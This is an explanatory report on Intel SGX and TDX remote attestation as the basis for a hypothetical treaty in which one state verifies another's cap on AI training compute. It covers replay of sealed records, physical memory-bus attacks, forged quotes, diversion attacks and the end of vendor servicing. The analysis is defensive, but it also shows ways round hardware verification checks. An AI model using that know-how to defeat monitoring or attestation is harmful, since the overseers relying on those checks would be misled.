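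Those are worst cases, because the engine keeps recently used counters in a small cache and needs only two lines from memory when the right counter is there. In Gueron's test, which ran one program on ten different inputs, the engine slowed the program by between 2.2% and 14%, or 5.5% on average. That program fitted inside the protected region. With a database spread over hundreds of gigabytes, the right counter would probably be in the cache less often, so the slowdown would be greater.

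Intel could have kept the tree short by enlarging the part stored on the chip, but Johnson and colleagues point out that doubling that part only doubles the protected memory. To cover 512 GB with no more than six reads, it would have to grow from 4 KB to 16 MB. The tree also takes up memory. If the engine's records took the same share of the region as before, they would fill 128 GB of the 512 GB.

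Customers had meanwhile begun to put whole applications inside enclaves, which Intel had expected to hold small pieces of code. Johnson and colleagues concluded that removing the integrity tree was best, which left only a small encryption delay on each memory access.

Intel had looked at other ways to keep replay protection. The patent *Tree-less integrity and replay memory protection for trusted execution environment* (Bhattacharyya, Chhabra and colleagues, 2019) describes an approach that uses memory inside the processor's package. Three of the inventors also wrote the paper on multi-processor servers. This approach would have been expensive at server scale, because a 56-bit counter for every line in 512 GB of memory takes up 56 GB. The patent is weak evidence that Intel could have sold such a processor, but it does suggest that cost was the obstacle.

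### What the server design still protects

The server version encrypts enclave memory with AES-XTS, a standard method, under a key reserved for SGX. It uses no counters or tree. The access controls inside the processor are unchanged.

Removing the tree also created a problem with software attacks, some of which the tree had blocked. On a complicated server, two addresses can point to the same place in memory. Malicious software could use the second address to get around the access controls and change an enclave's data. In the original design, the tags exposed such changes.

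Johnson and colleagues describe two replacements for this protection. Server memory has spare bits for correcting errors, and Intel uses one of them to mark whether an enclave or ordinary software last wrote each line of memory. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the system treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The mark doesn't help when two addresses for the same memory both lie inside the enclave region, so Intel's firmware checks for such pairs when the machine starts. With these additions, Intel considers the server version as well protected against software attacks as the original.

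SGX on servers is much weaker than it was on consumer chips against someone with physical access to the memory chips. On some processors, Intel now offers an optional mode that stores a 28-bit tag with each line of memory (Intel, 2026). The tag fits in the error-correction bits, so it adds no memory traffic, but it leaves less room for correcting errors. The mode also has no counter to track changes to a line, so an old line put back with its old tag still matches.

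| Protection against physical attacks on memory | Original SGX | Server SGX | Server SGX with optional tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the contents secret | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Detects altered contents | Yes | No | Partly |
| Detects old contents put back | Yes | No | No |

The first row has "partly" because Intel changed how it describes the server design. In a paper Intel first published in March 2021, Johnson and colleagues answered "yes" for secrecy, with a note that this held only if the attacker saw the encrypted data once and did not watch it change. In its 2026 paper, Intel answers "partial", with much the same note.

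A customer could easily have missed this, although Intel did not hide any of it. Intel wanted existing SGX programs to "just work" on either kind of processor. The trade publication CRN, in *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features*, accurately but incompletely described the server version as an expansion, with larger enclaves among its new capabilities.

A verifier can find out which type of SGX a machine has. Intel (2020) requires each machine's certificate to state the type, either "Standard" or "Scalable". Fortanix, an enclave software company, explains in the comments of its certificate-handling code, *pckcrt.rs*, that "Scalable" machines protect only the confidentiality of enclave memory. It also lists a third type that adds integrity. Any of these types would satisfy an agreement that required only "a valid SGX quote".

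SGX on servers dropped replay protection to make room for databases. The two states would have lost this protection for very little gain, because they have no such databases and their checking program, which reads some records and reports an answer, would probably fit in the original 96 MB.

### Saved records and the missing counter

The tree protected memory only while a machine was running. A program that keeps records for years also has to save them to disk. SGX supports this through sealing, in which the enclave encrypts its data with a key tied to its own identity and to that particular machine. The machine's owner can't read or alter a sealed file, but can replace it with an older copy, which the enclave will accept because it is genuine.

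On consumer chips, Intel's Platform Services Enclave let other enclaves detect when someone had restored an old copy of their saved data. It gave them access to a trusted clock and a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. A program could raise the counter each time it saved its records and write the new value into the sealed file. If the program later restarted and found 41 in the file but 57 on the counter, the file was an old copy.

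These services ran on a separate security controller, which Intel calls the CSME. When a developer, Jangid__Mohit_Kumar, asked on Intel's forum how to prevent replay of sealed data without the counters, an Intel employee explained that servers do not ship with that controller. In its Linux release notes, Intel (2025) lists the platform services as unsupported on its servers from the Xeon E3 line onwards, so server customers seem never to have had them.

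Consumer machines then began to lose these services too. Intel removed them from its Linux software, in version 2.7 according to the release notes or version 2.9 according to a support page. They lasted longer on Windows, but Intel expects to stop servicing the Windows version of its SGX software by the end of 2026.

In the two-state example, a checking program could no longer detect that its sealed file had been replaced with an older copy. Suppose the program keeps a running total of the operations used to train one model, and the total is at 60% of the cap on March 1. The inspected state copies the sealed file that day. By March 20 the total has reached 95%. The state then stops the program, restores the old file and restarts the program. The total returns to 60%, with nearly three weeks of operations missing. Without a trusted clock, the program can't even measure how long it was switched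 off.

Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* suggests substitutes. Some cloud providers use a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip found in many computers, for counters, and some rely on a central clock elsewhere for time. In both cases the enclave must send its request through ordinary software on the same machine. A cloud customer might accept this, but in the example the inspected state controls that software. If the answers are signed, the inspected state cannot forge them, but it can still delay or block them. The verifying state would also have to trust whoever made the extra chip.

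The verifying state could instead do the counting itself. Each quote would include a hash of the program's current records, and at the next inspection the verifying state would check that the new records continued from the old ones. The inspected state could then no longer restore records from before the last inspection, but it could still erase anything recorded since, which could be up to a month of records if inspections were monthly.

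To close that gap, the program could send the verifying state a new hash every time it saved, and restart only after that state confirmed the latest one. This works with any vendor's enclave, but each state could stop the other's checking program from restarting by not answering, which might well cause disputes between states that don't trust each other.

### When the owner is the party being checked

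The TEE.fail attack followed earlier findings about 3rd-generation Xeon processors (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). By October 2025, researchers with physical access had therefore defeated server SGX's protections on every generation from the 3rd to Xeon 6. Intel treats such attacks as out of scope and is not offering a fix, so a machine vulnerable to them can presumably still receive the status "UpToDate".

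Switching to another product would not obviously help. Intel says TDX does not defend against physical replay either. AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations.

Johnson and colleagues wrote about hosts that do not want access to their customers' data and want to be able to prove they have none. Secret Labs, which runs a network that relies on enclaves, had that kind of host in mind when it responded to the 2025 findings. It said physical access was essentially impossible in its cloud environments, and it is working with others on a way to prove that a machine sits in a trustworthy data centre.

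For the two states, the same proof would only confirm that the machine sits in a building run by the inspected state, which has engineers, money and ten years to attack it. Intel's promise for server SGX therefore doesn't cover attacks by the inspected state, which the agreement is meant to guard against. The states could still use the hardware if they guarded it physically, for instance in a sealed room that neither could enter alone, but much of the assurance would then come from the room.

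Returning to the original chips would be a poor solution, even if the states could find enough of them. The tree protects data in the memory chips, but the processor has to decrypt that data to use it, and many of the worst flaws in SGX have leaked secrets from inside the processor. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025), a survey that has needed extending every year, has a section on attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use. Intel's Linux release notes record fixes for SGX vulnerabilities published in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Gueron also acknowledged that the original engine did not try to hide which lines of memory a program was writing to, or when.

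In August 2024, after a researcher said they had extracted a key from one of Intel's older platforms, Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted, and that even if someone broke the encryption, the key would work only for the individual system under attack. That is reassuring for a company with millions of chips in use, but it would be less so for the verifying state, because the inspected state might need only one genuine machine that can be made to give false reports.

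## What has to be rebuilt when SGX gives way to TDX?

If the inspected state wants to use Xeon processors newer than Diamond Rapids, the two states will have to move their checking program from an SGX enclave to a TDX confidential virtual machine. Intel has written a guide to the move, but Antipov notes that no automatic replacement works for every enclave. The program's arithmetic can stay the same, but most of what surrounds it has to change.

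### From one program to a whole computer

An SGX enclave can hold the checking program, a few libraries and nothing else. TDX protects only whole virtual machines, so the states must also supply an operating system and the virtual firmware that starts the machine. The operating system's core, the kernel, manages the machine's memory, files and network connections.

Both states would have to inspect all of this code. SGX protects a program from every operating system on the machine, while TDX protects it from the host's operating system but not from the one inside the virtual machine. An attacker who broke into that inner kernel could change the checking program's answer, and the quote would still appear valid.

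The inspected state would be well placed to attack the virtual machine because it runs the host. The host supplies the virtual machine's disk, network and other simulated devices, and the state can send malformed data through any of them. Programmers wrote much of the device code in Linux, the usual choice of operating system, assuming that the hardware would not send malicious data. Intel publishes separate guidance on hardening the kernel inside a TDX virtual machine.

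Linux has about 40 million lines of source code, but most of them support hardware the virtual machine does not have, and the two states could leave those out. They would want a small, specialised virtual machine with a lightweight operating system, which Intel lists among the uses of TDX. Even then, they would probably have to read hundreds of thousands of lines, compared with perhaps a few thousand for the checking program.

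Confidential containers, which the guide also suggests, would not reduce the amount of code to inspect. With these, a developer supplies only an application package, which runs in a ready-made virtual machine. That saves a company a lot of work, but the two states would also have to inspect the virtual machine, including the software that fetches and checks the package.

It also becomes harder to guarantee that the program cannot take in new code after it starts, because an operating system is designed to load and run programs. The states would have to remove remote login and the software installer, and make the system files read-only.

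In one respect, TDX lets the states inspect more of what they would want to see. Intel's TDX module is the software that creates and manages the protected virtual machines. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs in its own isolated range of memory, and the processor attests to it. Intel publishes the module's source code, but the corresponding parts of SGX are in the processor's circuits and in unpublished microcode, so outsiders have to take them on trust.

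### What the verifying state compares

With SGX, the verifying state checks the program against one 256-bit hash. A TDX quote has a 384-bit hash of the virtual machine's starting memory, which usually contains just the firmware, and four more 384-bit registers for whatever the machine loads afterwards.

The registers work by accumulation. Each starts at zero, and software inside the virtual machine updates it before running the next component:

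new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Suppose a register starts at 0 and records the kernel K, then the system files F. It contains R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(K)) after the first step and R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(F)) after the second, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. A different kernel gives a different R₁ and so a different R₂. Nobody can set the register directly, and returning it to the approved value would require finding an input that produces a chosen hash, which is not feasible.

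The TDX module measures the firmware, the firmware measures the kernel, and so on. Each measurement is only as reliable as the software that made it. The chain is longer than in SGX, where the processor measures the whole program itself.

The chain of measurements may also end before it reaches the states' checking program. Linux normally starts from a small initial set of system files, which the earlier software measures, and then reads other programs from disk, which Linux may not measure. If the checking program is on the disk, the inspected state could replace it and still produce a genuine quote with every expected value. The states can prevent this by including the program in the initial system files.

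| What the verifying state records | SGX | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code | One hash of the enclave | A hash of the firmware, plus registers covering the kernel, system files and program |
| Approved settings | Debugging switched off | Debugging switched off, plus start-up options and memory layout |
| Acceptable Intel versions | Processor security version and Quoting Enclave | The same, plus the TDX module |

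The settings can cause false alarms. The firmware records the memory layout that the host gives it, so the inspected state could change a register just by giving the virtual machine more memory. The states could fix the layout in advance, or the virtual machine could send an ordered log of everything it measured. The verifying state would recompute the registers from the log, confirm that they match the signed values and then judge each entry separately.

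Keeping the approved list current is probably the larger burden. An SGX hash changes when the states revise their program or its libraries. The TDX values also change when they patch the kernel or the firmware, and Linux developers release patches frequently. If the states approved four new images a year, they would have to inspect forty over a ten-year agreement. Whenever they disagreed about an image, the inspected state would have to either keep running the old version or submit quotes that the verifying state had not agreed to accept.

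With both SGX and TDX, a valid quote doesn't prove which server the verifier is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on diversion attacks, in which a client checks evidence from a genuine machine but is connected to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected real systems, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

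In the two-state example, the program's answer is inside the signed quote, so no one could alter it by diverting the connection. But the inspected state could run the approved image on a spare server and feed it harmless records. The verifying state would need a list of particular machines as well as approved code.

### Saving records between runs

TDX launched without an equivalent of SGX's sealing keys. These keys are tied to one machine, so they would work poorly for cloud companies, which move virtual machines between servers.

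The usual substitute is a key service on another computer. When the virtual machine starts, it sends the service a quote. The service checks the quote and releases the key to the encrypted disk.

For the two states, the difficulty is who runs the service. If the verifying state ran it and then got hold of a copy of the disk, it could read the inspected state's records. If the inspected state ran it, it could decrypt the records and edit them. They could split the key instead. Each state would choose a random number, a and b, and the disk key would be

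k = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each state would send its number only after checking the virtual machine's quote, and neither number alone reveals anything about k. Either state could still stop the program from restarting by withholding its half.

The states may not need a secret key. The records describe the inspected state's own hardware, so there is little reason to hide them from it. The program could write them to an ordinary disk and include their hash in each quote. When it restarted, it would read the records and the latest quote, verify the quote's signature and confirm that the hash matched. The inspected state could not edit the records undetected, but it could supply an older set with its matching quote. As with SGX's sealed files, the verifying state would therefore have to confirm the latest hash before each restart.

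This redesign is possible because the two states need their records to be authentic rather than secret. A company that stores its customers' encryption keys in an enclave can't do this and would need a key service.

### TDX quotes still need an SGX enclave

TDX, the successor to SGX, has relied on SGX for its attestation evidence. An SGX enclave on the same server, called the Quoting Enclave, checks and signs the TDX virtual machine's report. A talk by Intel (2024) described TDX's remote attestation as "leveraging SGX attestation", and an Intel white paper lists the Quoting Enclave among the components that a TDX virtual machine has to trust.

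A customer who moved from SGX to TDX still had SGX in the trusted computing base, because an SGX enclave held the attestation key that signed TDX quotes. Anyone who stole that key could sign false quotes, even if TDX itself worked correctly.

Diamond Rapids has SGX, so it can keep using this method. Later processors can't. They also can't use an older server's Quoting Enclave, because that enclave could not check their reports, so Intel has to provide another way to sign quotes.

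Intel is developing a way for the TDX module to produce quotes itself. Intel engineer Xu (2026), in *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension*, submitted changes to the Linux kernel on June 18 that would let it do so. The new method uses the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard for building up evidence layer by layer. A chip with DICE starts from a secret that never leaves it. Before a layer of firmware runs, the layer beneath measures it and mixes the measurement into the secret that it passes up. The keys at each layer therefore depend on the chip and on all the code below, and a chain of certificates connects them.

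Xu writes that DICE "replaces SGX-based attestation" and moves away from Intel's proprietary formats. DICE also removes the need to first get a certificate from an Intel service, because the quote will contain all the attestation evidence.

If the new method works for multi-processor servers without registration, the inspected state could bring a repaired server back into use without Intel's help. That could remove one way in which verification depends on Intel's product plans. The verifying state would presumably still need Intel's root key and its list of patched versions.

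The change would be easier for the checking program than for the verifying state, which would need new software to read the new quotes. Google engineer Sean Christopherson asked why the host still had to take part if the TDX module could make the quote. Intel engineer Edgecombe (2026) replied on the Linux kernel mailing list that keeping the host involved let the virtual machine request quotes in the same way as before. The host would also queue the requests, because the hardware can handle only a limited number.

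Intel has not firmly committed to this design. The specification for the quoting extension dates from February 2026, and Intel lists it among documents that "are not final and are subject to change based on feedback". Xu's changes were in their second version in June and still needed review. Neither Xu's message nor Intel's list of specifications specifies which processor generation will switch, or when. The TDX module will very likely sign quotes after Diamond Rapids, because Intel is building that method and the old one will no longer work. However, an agreement made today could not cite a final specification for the new method.

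The verifying state would probably have to accept both kinds of quote for years. A Diamond Rapids server bought in 2027 could still be in use beside one bought in 2030 that had no SGX. The two states would have to agree in advance on how each server would prove the same thing.

### Large workloads and accelerators

Being able to run unmodified software helps modestly with a small checking program, because the states have to adapt the program to an enclave only once. It helps more with AI training, which uses huge programs that nobody would want to rewrite.

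Training also runs mainly on accelerators. An accelerator normally cannot access a TDX virtual machine's protected memory, so the two exchange data through a "bounce buffer", an area of unprotected memory that both can use. The virtual machine encrypts the data and copies it there, and the accelerator collects and decrypts it. The extra copying and encryption take time, which an April 2026 paper listed by Intel measures for TDX with Nvidia's H100.

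TDX Connect, which Intel classes as version 2.0 of TDX, lets an accelerator read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. The accelerator must first prove its identity and which firmware it is running. If the virtual machine accepts the evidence, the accelerator joins the virtual machine's protected environment. SGX has no comparable feature for enclaves.

The two-state example assumes that the training records are true. With TDX Connect, the checking program could take data straight from an accelerator that had identified itself, instead of from files written by the inspected state's own software, and the host could not alter the data on the way. The accelerator's firmware would have to report something useful, such as the number of operations, and both states would have to trust the company that wrote the firmware. The states would then depend on Nvidia's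 product plans as well as Intel's.

The arrangement would also put the training job inside the confidential virtual machine, because the accelerator would be working there. The checking program would then share that virtual machine with a large amount of code that the inspected state wrote and wants to keep secret. An enclave would have kept the two apart. TDX has a feature called partitioning that can divide one protected virtual machine into several parts. The states could put the checking program in the controlling part and the training software in another, but they would have to inspect the software that keeps the two parts separate.

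TDX Connect has taken longer to become usable than Intel expected. In 2025, Intel announced that Xeon 6 supported it and that Nvidia planned to support it in its Blackwell accelerators. Intel thought the surrounding software would probably be ready later that year. In June 2026, with the processors already on sale, Linux developers were still reviewing the groundwork. Xu's team had first submitted it with the code for attaching protected devices, then decided to begin with quoting because it was simpler. In September 2026, Intel issued a draft of a new interface for a simplified TDX Connect architecture.

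### How well tested is TDX?

TDX has been on the market only since 2023, so researchers have had far less time to attack it than SGX. Intel has invited large customers to examine it. Google Project Zero (2023), a team of vulnerability researchers, reviewed version 1.0 with Google Cloud before its release and confirmed ten vulnerabilities. Microsoft and Intel later reviewed version 1.5, focusing on the feature that moves a running virtual machine between servers.

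Google then spent five months reviewing version 1.5 of the TDX module with Intel's help. According to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, the reviewers read the module's code by hand, wrote their own tools to find bugs and test attacks, and used AI systems, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has fixed, and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Google reported that the standard code-analysis tools Frama-C and CodeQL found little.

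Google's researchers, quoted by CRN, wrote that the most serious flaw would have let an untrusted operator "completely compromise the security guarantees of TDX". In the two-state example, that operator is the inspected state. Intel had already released the affected code, whereas the 2023 review covered a version that was not yet on sale.

The two reviews examined different code with different tools, so the fall from ten vulnerabilities to five does not show that TDX became twice as safe. The second count is worrying mainly because Google found such a serious flaw after earlier reviews had gone through much of the design. Other flaws very likely remain. However, outsiders could find these flaws because Intel let them read the code, and Intel can repair the TDX module with a software update.

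Google's second review left out the SGX Quoting Enclave and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. A good result for the TDX module therefore could not show that the whole process that produces a quote was secure. Physical attacks also remain a problem. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used a small device on the memory connection to forge TDX's attestation reports (*DDRop*).

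TDX's interfaces are also still changing. Intel has published a list of incompatibilities between versions 1.0 and 1.5 that may affect both hosts and virtual machines. In August 2026, it issued a "full rewrite" of the processor specification for TDX, which was last revised in 2021 (Intel, 2026). The hardware may not have been redesigned, but anyone who had built on the old specification would have to check the new one to find out.

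In the November 2026 specification for the TDX module, Intel (2026) writes that it "does not guarantee the availability of these interfaces in any future product". The August processor specification has the same sentence. This is routine legal language, and Intel is investing heavily in TDX, so the sentence is no sign that it plans to drop the technology. But two states that rebuilt their checking program around these documents would have no promise from Intel that the next generation of processors could run it.

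## Can hardware already installed stop producing usable evidence?

If the two states kept their existing SGX servers to avoid moving to TDX, they would still need certificates, patch lists and patches from Intel. Intel could stop supplying any one of these while continuing the others, and the effect on an installed machine would depend on which one it stopped.

### Certificates, patch lists and patches

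If Intel stopped issuing certificates, a working server could keep using the one it had. But when an owner replaces a processor in a 3rd-generation or later Xeon server, SGX is off at the next start and stays off until the owner resets it in the machine's firmware, according to VMware's *Limitations of Virtual Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in vSphere*. The repaired server then needs a new certificate, which Intel would no longer issue.

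When a processor is patched, Intel has to certify a new key for it, because the processor mixes its patch version into the certification key. Including the version prevents an owner from passing off an unpatched machine as a patched one.

The list of patched versions can expire in two ways. A stored copy lasts 30 days, and the certificate for the key Intel uses to sign the list also expires. One such certificate ran from May 21, 2018, to May 21, 2025. Before it expired, Kimura, who works for the software company Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether a replacement would arrive in time, and an Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued one that day. If the replacement also lasts seven years, Intel would need to renew it in 2032 and again in 2039 to cover an agreement running from 2028 to 2043.

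Standard verification software rejects an expired list. The verifying state could set its software to ignore the expiry date, since the signature would still be genuine, but it would then be judging machines by what Intel knew when it last updated the list.

If only the patches stopped, nothing would change until someone found a flaw, which would then be permanent. Patches also depend on the company that built the server. Some of Intel's microcode fixes can take effect while the machine is running, but others are reflected in attestation only after the owner installs new system firmware from the manufacturer. A manufacturer that no longer supports an old model can therefore hold up a fix Intel has already made.

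### How Intel closed its first attestation service

SGX attestation originally used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a signature scheme that shows that a genuine Intel processor signed a quote without revealing which one. Each processor in a large group signs with its own private key, but the same public key verifies signatures from the whole group.

When a company sent a quote to Intel's service, the service verified the signature, checked whether Intel had revoked the key, compared the machine's patch level with current requirements and returned a signed result. The Quoting Enclave encrypted the signature so that only Intel's service could read it, and nobody else could therefore take over verification.

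Intel's *End of Life Announcement* stated that the company had restricted access to the test version of its attestation service from September 29, 2024, and would close the service itself on April 2, 2025. Intel closed it on schedule. The processors could still produce EPID quotes after that date, but their owners had nowhere to send them for verification.

Intel offered two replacements. One was another Intel-run service, which would leave customers about as dependent on the company as before. The other was the certificate-based method in the two-state example, which Intel calls ECDSA attestation after its signature algorithm. In a support article it reviewed in October 2022, Intel said that data-centre customers had moved to this method because it gave them more control and reduced their reliance on Intel's infrastructure.

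The new method is therefore better for the two states, but it needs a processor feature called Flexible Launch Control. This lets a machine's owner decide which enclaves may start, a decision Intel originally made. The earliest SGX chips lack the feature, and even chips that have it may not be able to use it. An Intel moderator warned on a forum that two Xeon E models supported it only if the machine's firmware enabled it, and advised buyers to check with the manufacturer.

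| Processors | EPID | Certificates | After April 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX chips without Flexible Launch Control | Yes | No | No attestation through Intel |
| Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 | Yes | Yes, if the firmware allows it | Could move to certificates |
| 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable and later | No | Yes | Unaffected |

Owners of Xeon E-2200 machines gained little time by moving off EPID. Intel lists servicing for those chips as ending on June 30, 2025, for some versions and June 30, 2026, for others, three and fifteen months after EPID closed.

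In Intel's defence, many of the stranded chips were already a poor source of evidence. An Intel employee posting as IPAS_Security had reminded customers in *End of Servicing Update for Skylake Products* that the first SGX chips for personal computers would get no security updates after September 2022. Intel kept checking quotes from those machines for another two and a half years.

Intel withdrew the software last. In version 2.28 of its SGX development kit, which followed the December 2025 release, it removed the EPID library and stopped distributing the enclaves that EPID needed. It also removed the Launch Enclave, which authorized other enclaves to start on older chips. Someone with one of those chips can keep an old copy of the kit but will not get later fixes to it.

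Intel also changes its certificate service over time. It planned to retire versions 2 and 3 of the service's interface, the commands that a customer's software uses to request certificates and patch lists, by October 31, 2025. It moved the date to April 30, 2026, and then to May 13, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*. This is a much smaller problem than the end of EPID, because a customer can fix it by updating software. But a verifying state that froze its software at the start of the agreement, so that both sides could trust it, would eventually be unable to download a patch list.

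### Staying on the approved list

A machine that uses certificates also has to keep up with Intel's rounds of TCB recovery. In August 2025, Intel disclosed flaws in Xeon 6 that its employees had found (Intel, 2025). The flaws might have let a privileged user of a machine running SGX or TDX gain more control than the design allows. In the two-state example, the inspected state is the privileged user.

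Intel released new microcode. To complete the recovery, each owner had to install it through a firmware update from the server's manufacturer and restart the machine.

Intel can also make mistakes in the list. Scott_R_Intel admitted in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that, in the May 2025 round, the newest version required a firmware update from some machines when a microcode update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. An inspected state that had done everything necessary would have failed to get the best result, and the verifying state might have suspected it of avoiding a patch.

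Servicing then ends in two stages. At the first date, Intel stops providing updates to the general market, though for some processors it may sell extended servicing to customers with a servicing agreement. At the second date, the end of the servicing lifetime, Intel stops providing updates altogether and no longer assesses whether new flaws affect the chip.

Intel writes that from the next TCB recovery after that second date, a machine with the chip "will not lead to any positive attestation result". The machine fails whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. This is a sensible default, because Intel is no longer looking for flaws, but it means that Intel can make an entire generation of servers start failing attestation without any change to the servers.

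A machine may also not fail verification until well after Intel stops servicing its chip. Suppose the chip's servicing lifetime ends on June 30, 2033, and the next TCB recovery comes in mid-August. A verifier using the newest list would see the machine fail that month. One using the default list, which runs a year behind, would see it fail in August 2034, so it could accept the machine for more than thirteen months after Intel had stopped assessing it. The delay could be longer if the next TCB recovery left SGX out, as the February 2026 one did.

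### A known flaw and no patch

If a machine has a flaw that Intel will never fix, the verifying state has to work out what the flaw would let the inspected state do. A flaw that lets the inspected state change an enclave's memory makes the enclave's evidence unusable, because the inspected state could change the answer. A flaw that only leaks data is as serious if it leaks the Quoting Enclave's attestation key, because the inspected state can then sign any answer it likes. Leaks of the records themselves matter less, because the records describe the inspected state's own hardware.

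A rough calculation shows how the value of a quote falls. Suppose the verifying state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is breaking the cap, and that an honest state always produces a quote with the answer "kept". Let f be the chance that a cheating state could forge the same quote. After receiving it, the verifying state should put the chance of cheating at

0.1f / (0.1f + 0.9)

If f is 1%, the answer is about 0.1%, so the inspection has been very informative. If f is 50%, the answer is about 5%. If the inspected state can forge a quote whenever it wants, f is 100% and the answer is still 10%, so the verifying state has learned nothing.

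The inspecting state has not learned that its rival is cheating, either, because every machine of the same model has the flaw, including those of honest owners. The answer "broken" would still deserve attention, because the inspected state has no obvious reason to forge it.

A newly published flaw also casts some doubt on earlier quotes. If the chip had the flaw from the start, the inspected state may have found it years earlier. The verifying state can at least guard against backdating by keeping each quote as it arrives, along with the certificates, the patch list and a record of the date. Nobody can then use a key that leaks in 2034 to replace a quote received in 2030.

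Keeping only the quote would not be enough, because the material needed to check it might no longer be available. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, describe the same problem with decisions made by AI models. They cite a count of 22 retired models with a median life of 16.4 months, whereas the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain documents on high-risk systems for ten years. They propose that the evidence a later reviewer would need be saved when the decision is made, on the assumption that the model will not be available later.

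### Ending sales and ending support

Intel can announce that it will stop selling a processor without saying how long it will patch it. On January 6, 2025, Intel (2025) issued an end-of-life notice for some of its 4th-generation Xeon processors, only two years after launching them. Intel's list of server processors with servicing end dates does not include the 4th generation, so customers do not yet have a published date for these chips' last security update.

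For comparison, Intel's notice for some first-generation Xeons sets September 26, 2025, as the last day for orders and November 30, 2027, as the last day for shipments, but does not mention servicing. In August, Intel brought the shipment date forward to fit the timetable of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products (Intel, 2026). Yet Intel's servicing list gives December 31, 2023, as the end of general updates for that generation. Some of the chips may come under separate terms for embedded systems, such as industrial equipment, which would explain why shipments continue after general updates end. Otherwise, Intel could be shipping new processors nearly four years after it stopped patching them for most customers.

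These chips do not have SGX, but the mismatch matters to anyone planning a long agreement. A state that sees SGX servers still on sale in 2031 should not assume that Intel will patch them for years.

Sales can also end at different times in different places. In another notice from August 2026, Intel (2026) set November 30, 2027, as the last shipment date for certain Xeon, Pentium and Atom processors in the EU and its neighbouring trade areas. If only one of the two states were in Europe, they might not be able to buy the same replacement parts.

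### A fifteen-year agreement signed in 2028

Suppose the two states sign a fifteen-year agreement at the end of June 2028, and the inspected state buys Diamond Rapids servers that month. The agreement runs until the end of June 2043. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel plans to release Coral Rapids in mid-2028, so the servers would soon be the older design.

Intel has promised security updates into the early 2030s without giving an exact end date. The 3rd-generation Xeons with SGX came out in 2021, and Intel lists June 30, 2027, as the end of their general updates, about six years later. If Diamond Rapids, due in 2027, is supported for the same period, its updates will end in 2033. The table uses 2033, a less favourable date of 2031, and a third case in which Intel sells three more years of extended servicing.

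It also allows for ordinary server replacement. Large cloud companies have mostly assumed in their accounts that a server lasts five or six years. The last two columns apply if the states accept a successor such as TDX when the replacements arrive, and if Intel services each new generation for as long as it is in use.

| Intel's last update for Diamond Rapids | Years covered by SGX | Years uncovered, SGX only | Years uncovered, successor after five years | Years uncovered, successor after six years |
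|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2031 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2033 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| June 2036, with paid servicing | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the states accept only SGX, nearly half of the agreement is uncovered even with the most favourable date for the end of Intel's updates. Accepting a successor to SGX could extend coverage by as much as ten years, while moving Intel's date by two years changes it by only two. The successor matters more because a fifteen-year agreement outlasts two or three sets of servers whatever Intel does. If updates continued until 2033, the first set would be due for replacement at about the time they stopped, and the main problem would be that the second set had no SGX.

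The zeros in the table are therefore optimistic, because they hold only if both states have inspected and approved the new checking program before the new servers arrive. If the states argued about the program for two years after the servers arrived, the agreement would have a two-year gap, even if Intel serviced everything on time.

The inspected state may also buy its servers at different times. Intel sets servicing dates by processor model, so a Diamond Rapids machine bought in 2031 would get only two years of updates if Intel stopped updating that model in 2033. Spare processors would help with breakdowns but would not delay that date.

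In the table, a year counts as uncovered once Intel stops patching, but a verifying state willing to overrule Intel's failing status might keep accepting quotes until someone published a serious flaw. The extra time would depend on how often flaws appear. In the five rounds of TCB recovery between February 2024 and February 2026, Intel lists four disclosures that required fixes on the main 3rd-generation Xeon servers, spread over two of the rounds. If Diamond Rapids had a similar record, the verifying state would probably gain a year or two before it had to judge a known, permanent flaw.

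## Which hardware security features have been dropped or priced up, and which have lasted?

Before treating Intel's withdrawal of SGX as bad luck and building their scheme on another feature, the two states would want to know whether chip makers often abandon such features and what the lasting ones have in common.

### Two other features Intel dropped or switched off

Intel launched Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) in 2015 with its Skylake processors, the same generation that introduced SGX. It designed MPX to catch buffer overflows, which occur when a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory and which attackers often exploit. A program built for MPX recorded where each block began and ended, and the processor checked those limits. The processor had only four registers for the limits, so the program had to keep the rest in tables in ordinary memory, and looking them up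 took time.

Tests in 2017 found that MPX added about 50% to a program's running time on average. Software tools that did a similar job were at least as fast and needed no special processor. MPX also failed on some common ways of writing C programs. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, removed support for it in 2019, and Linux developers did the same in 2020. Intel's programming manual lists MPX as removed from hardware from 2019 onwards, about four years after its launch. The retailer Apollo Office Systems still lists MPX as present on a Xeon processor from 2021.

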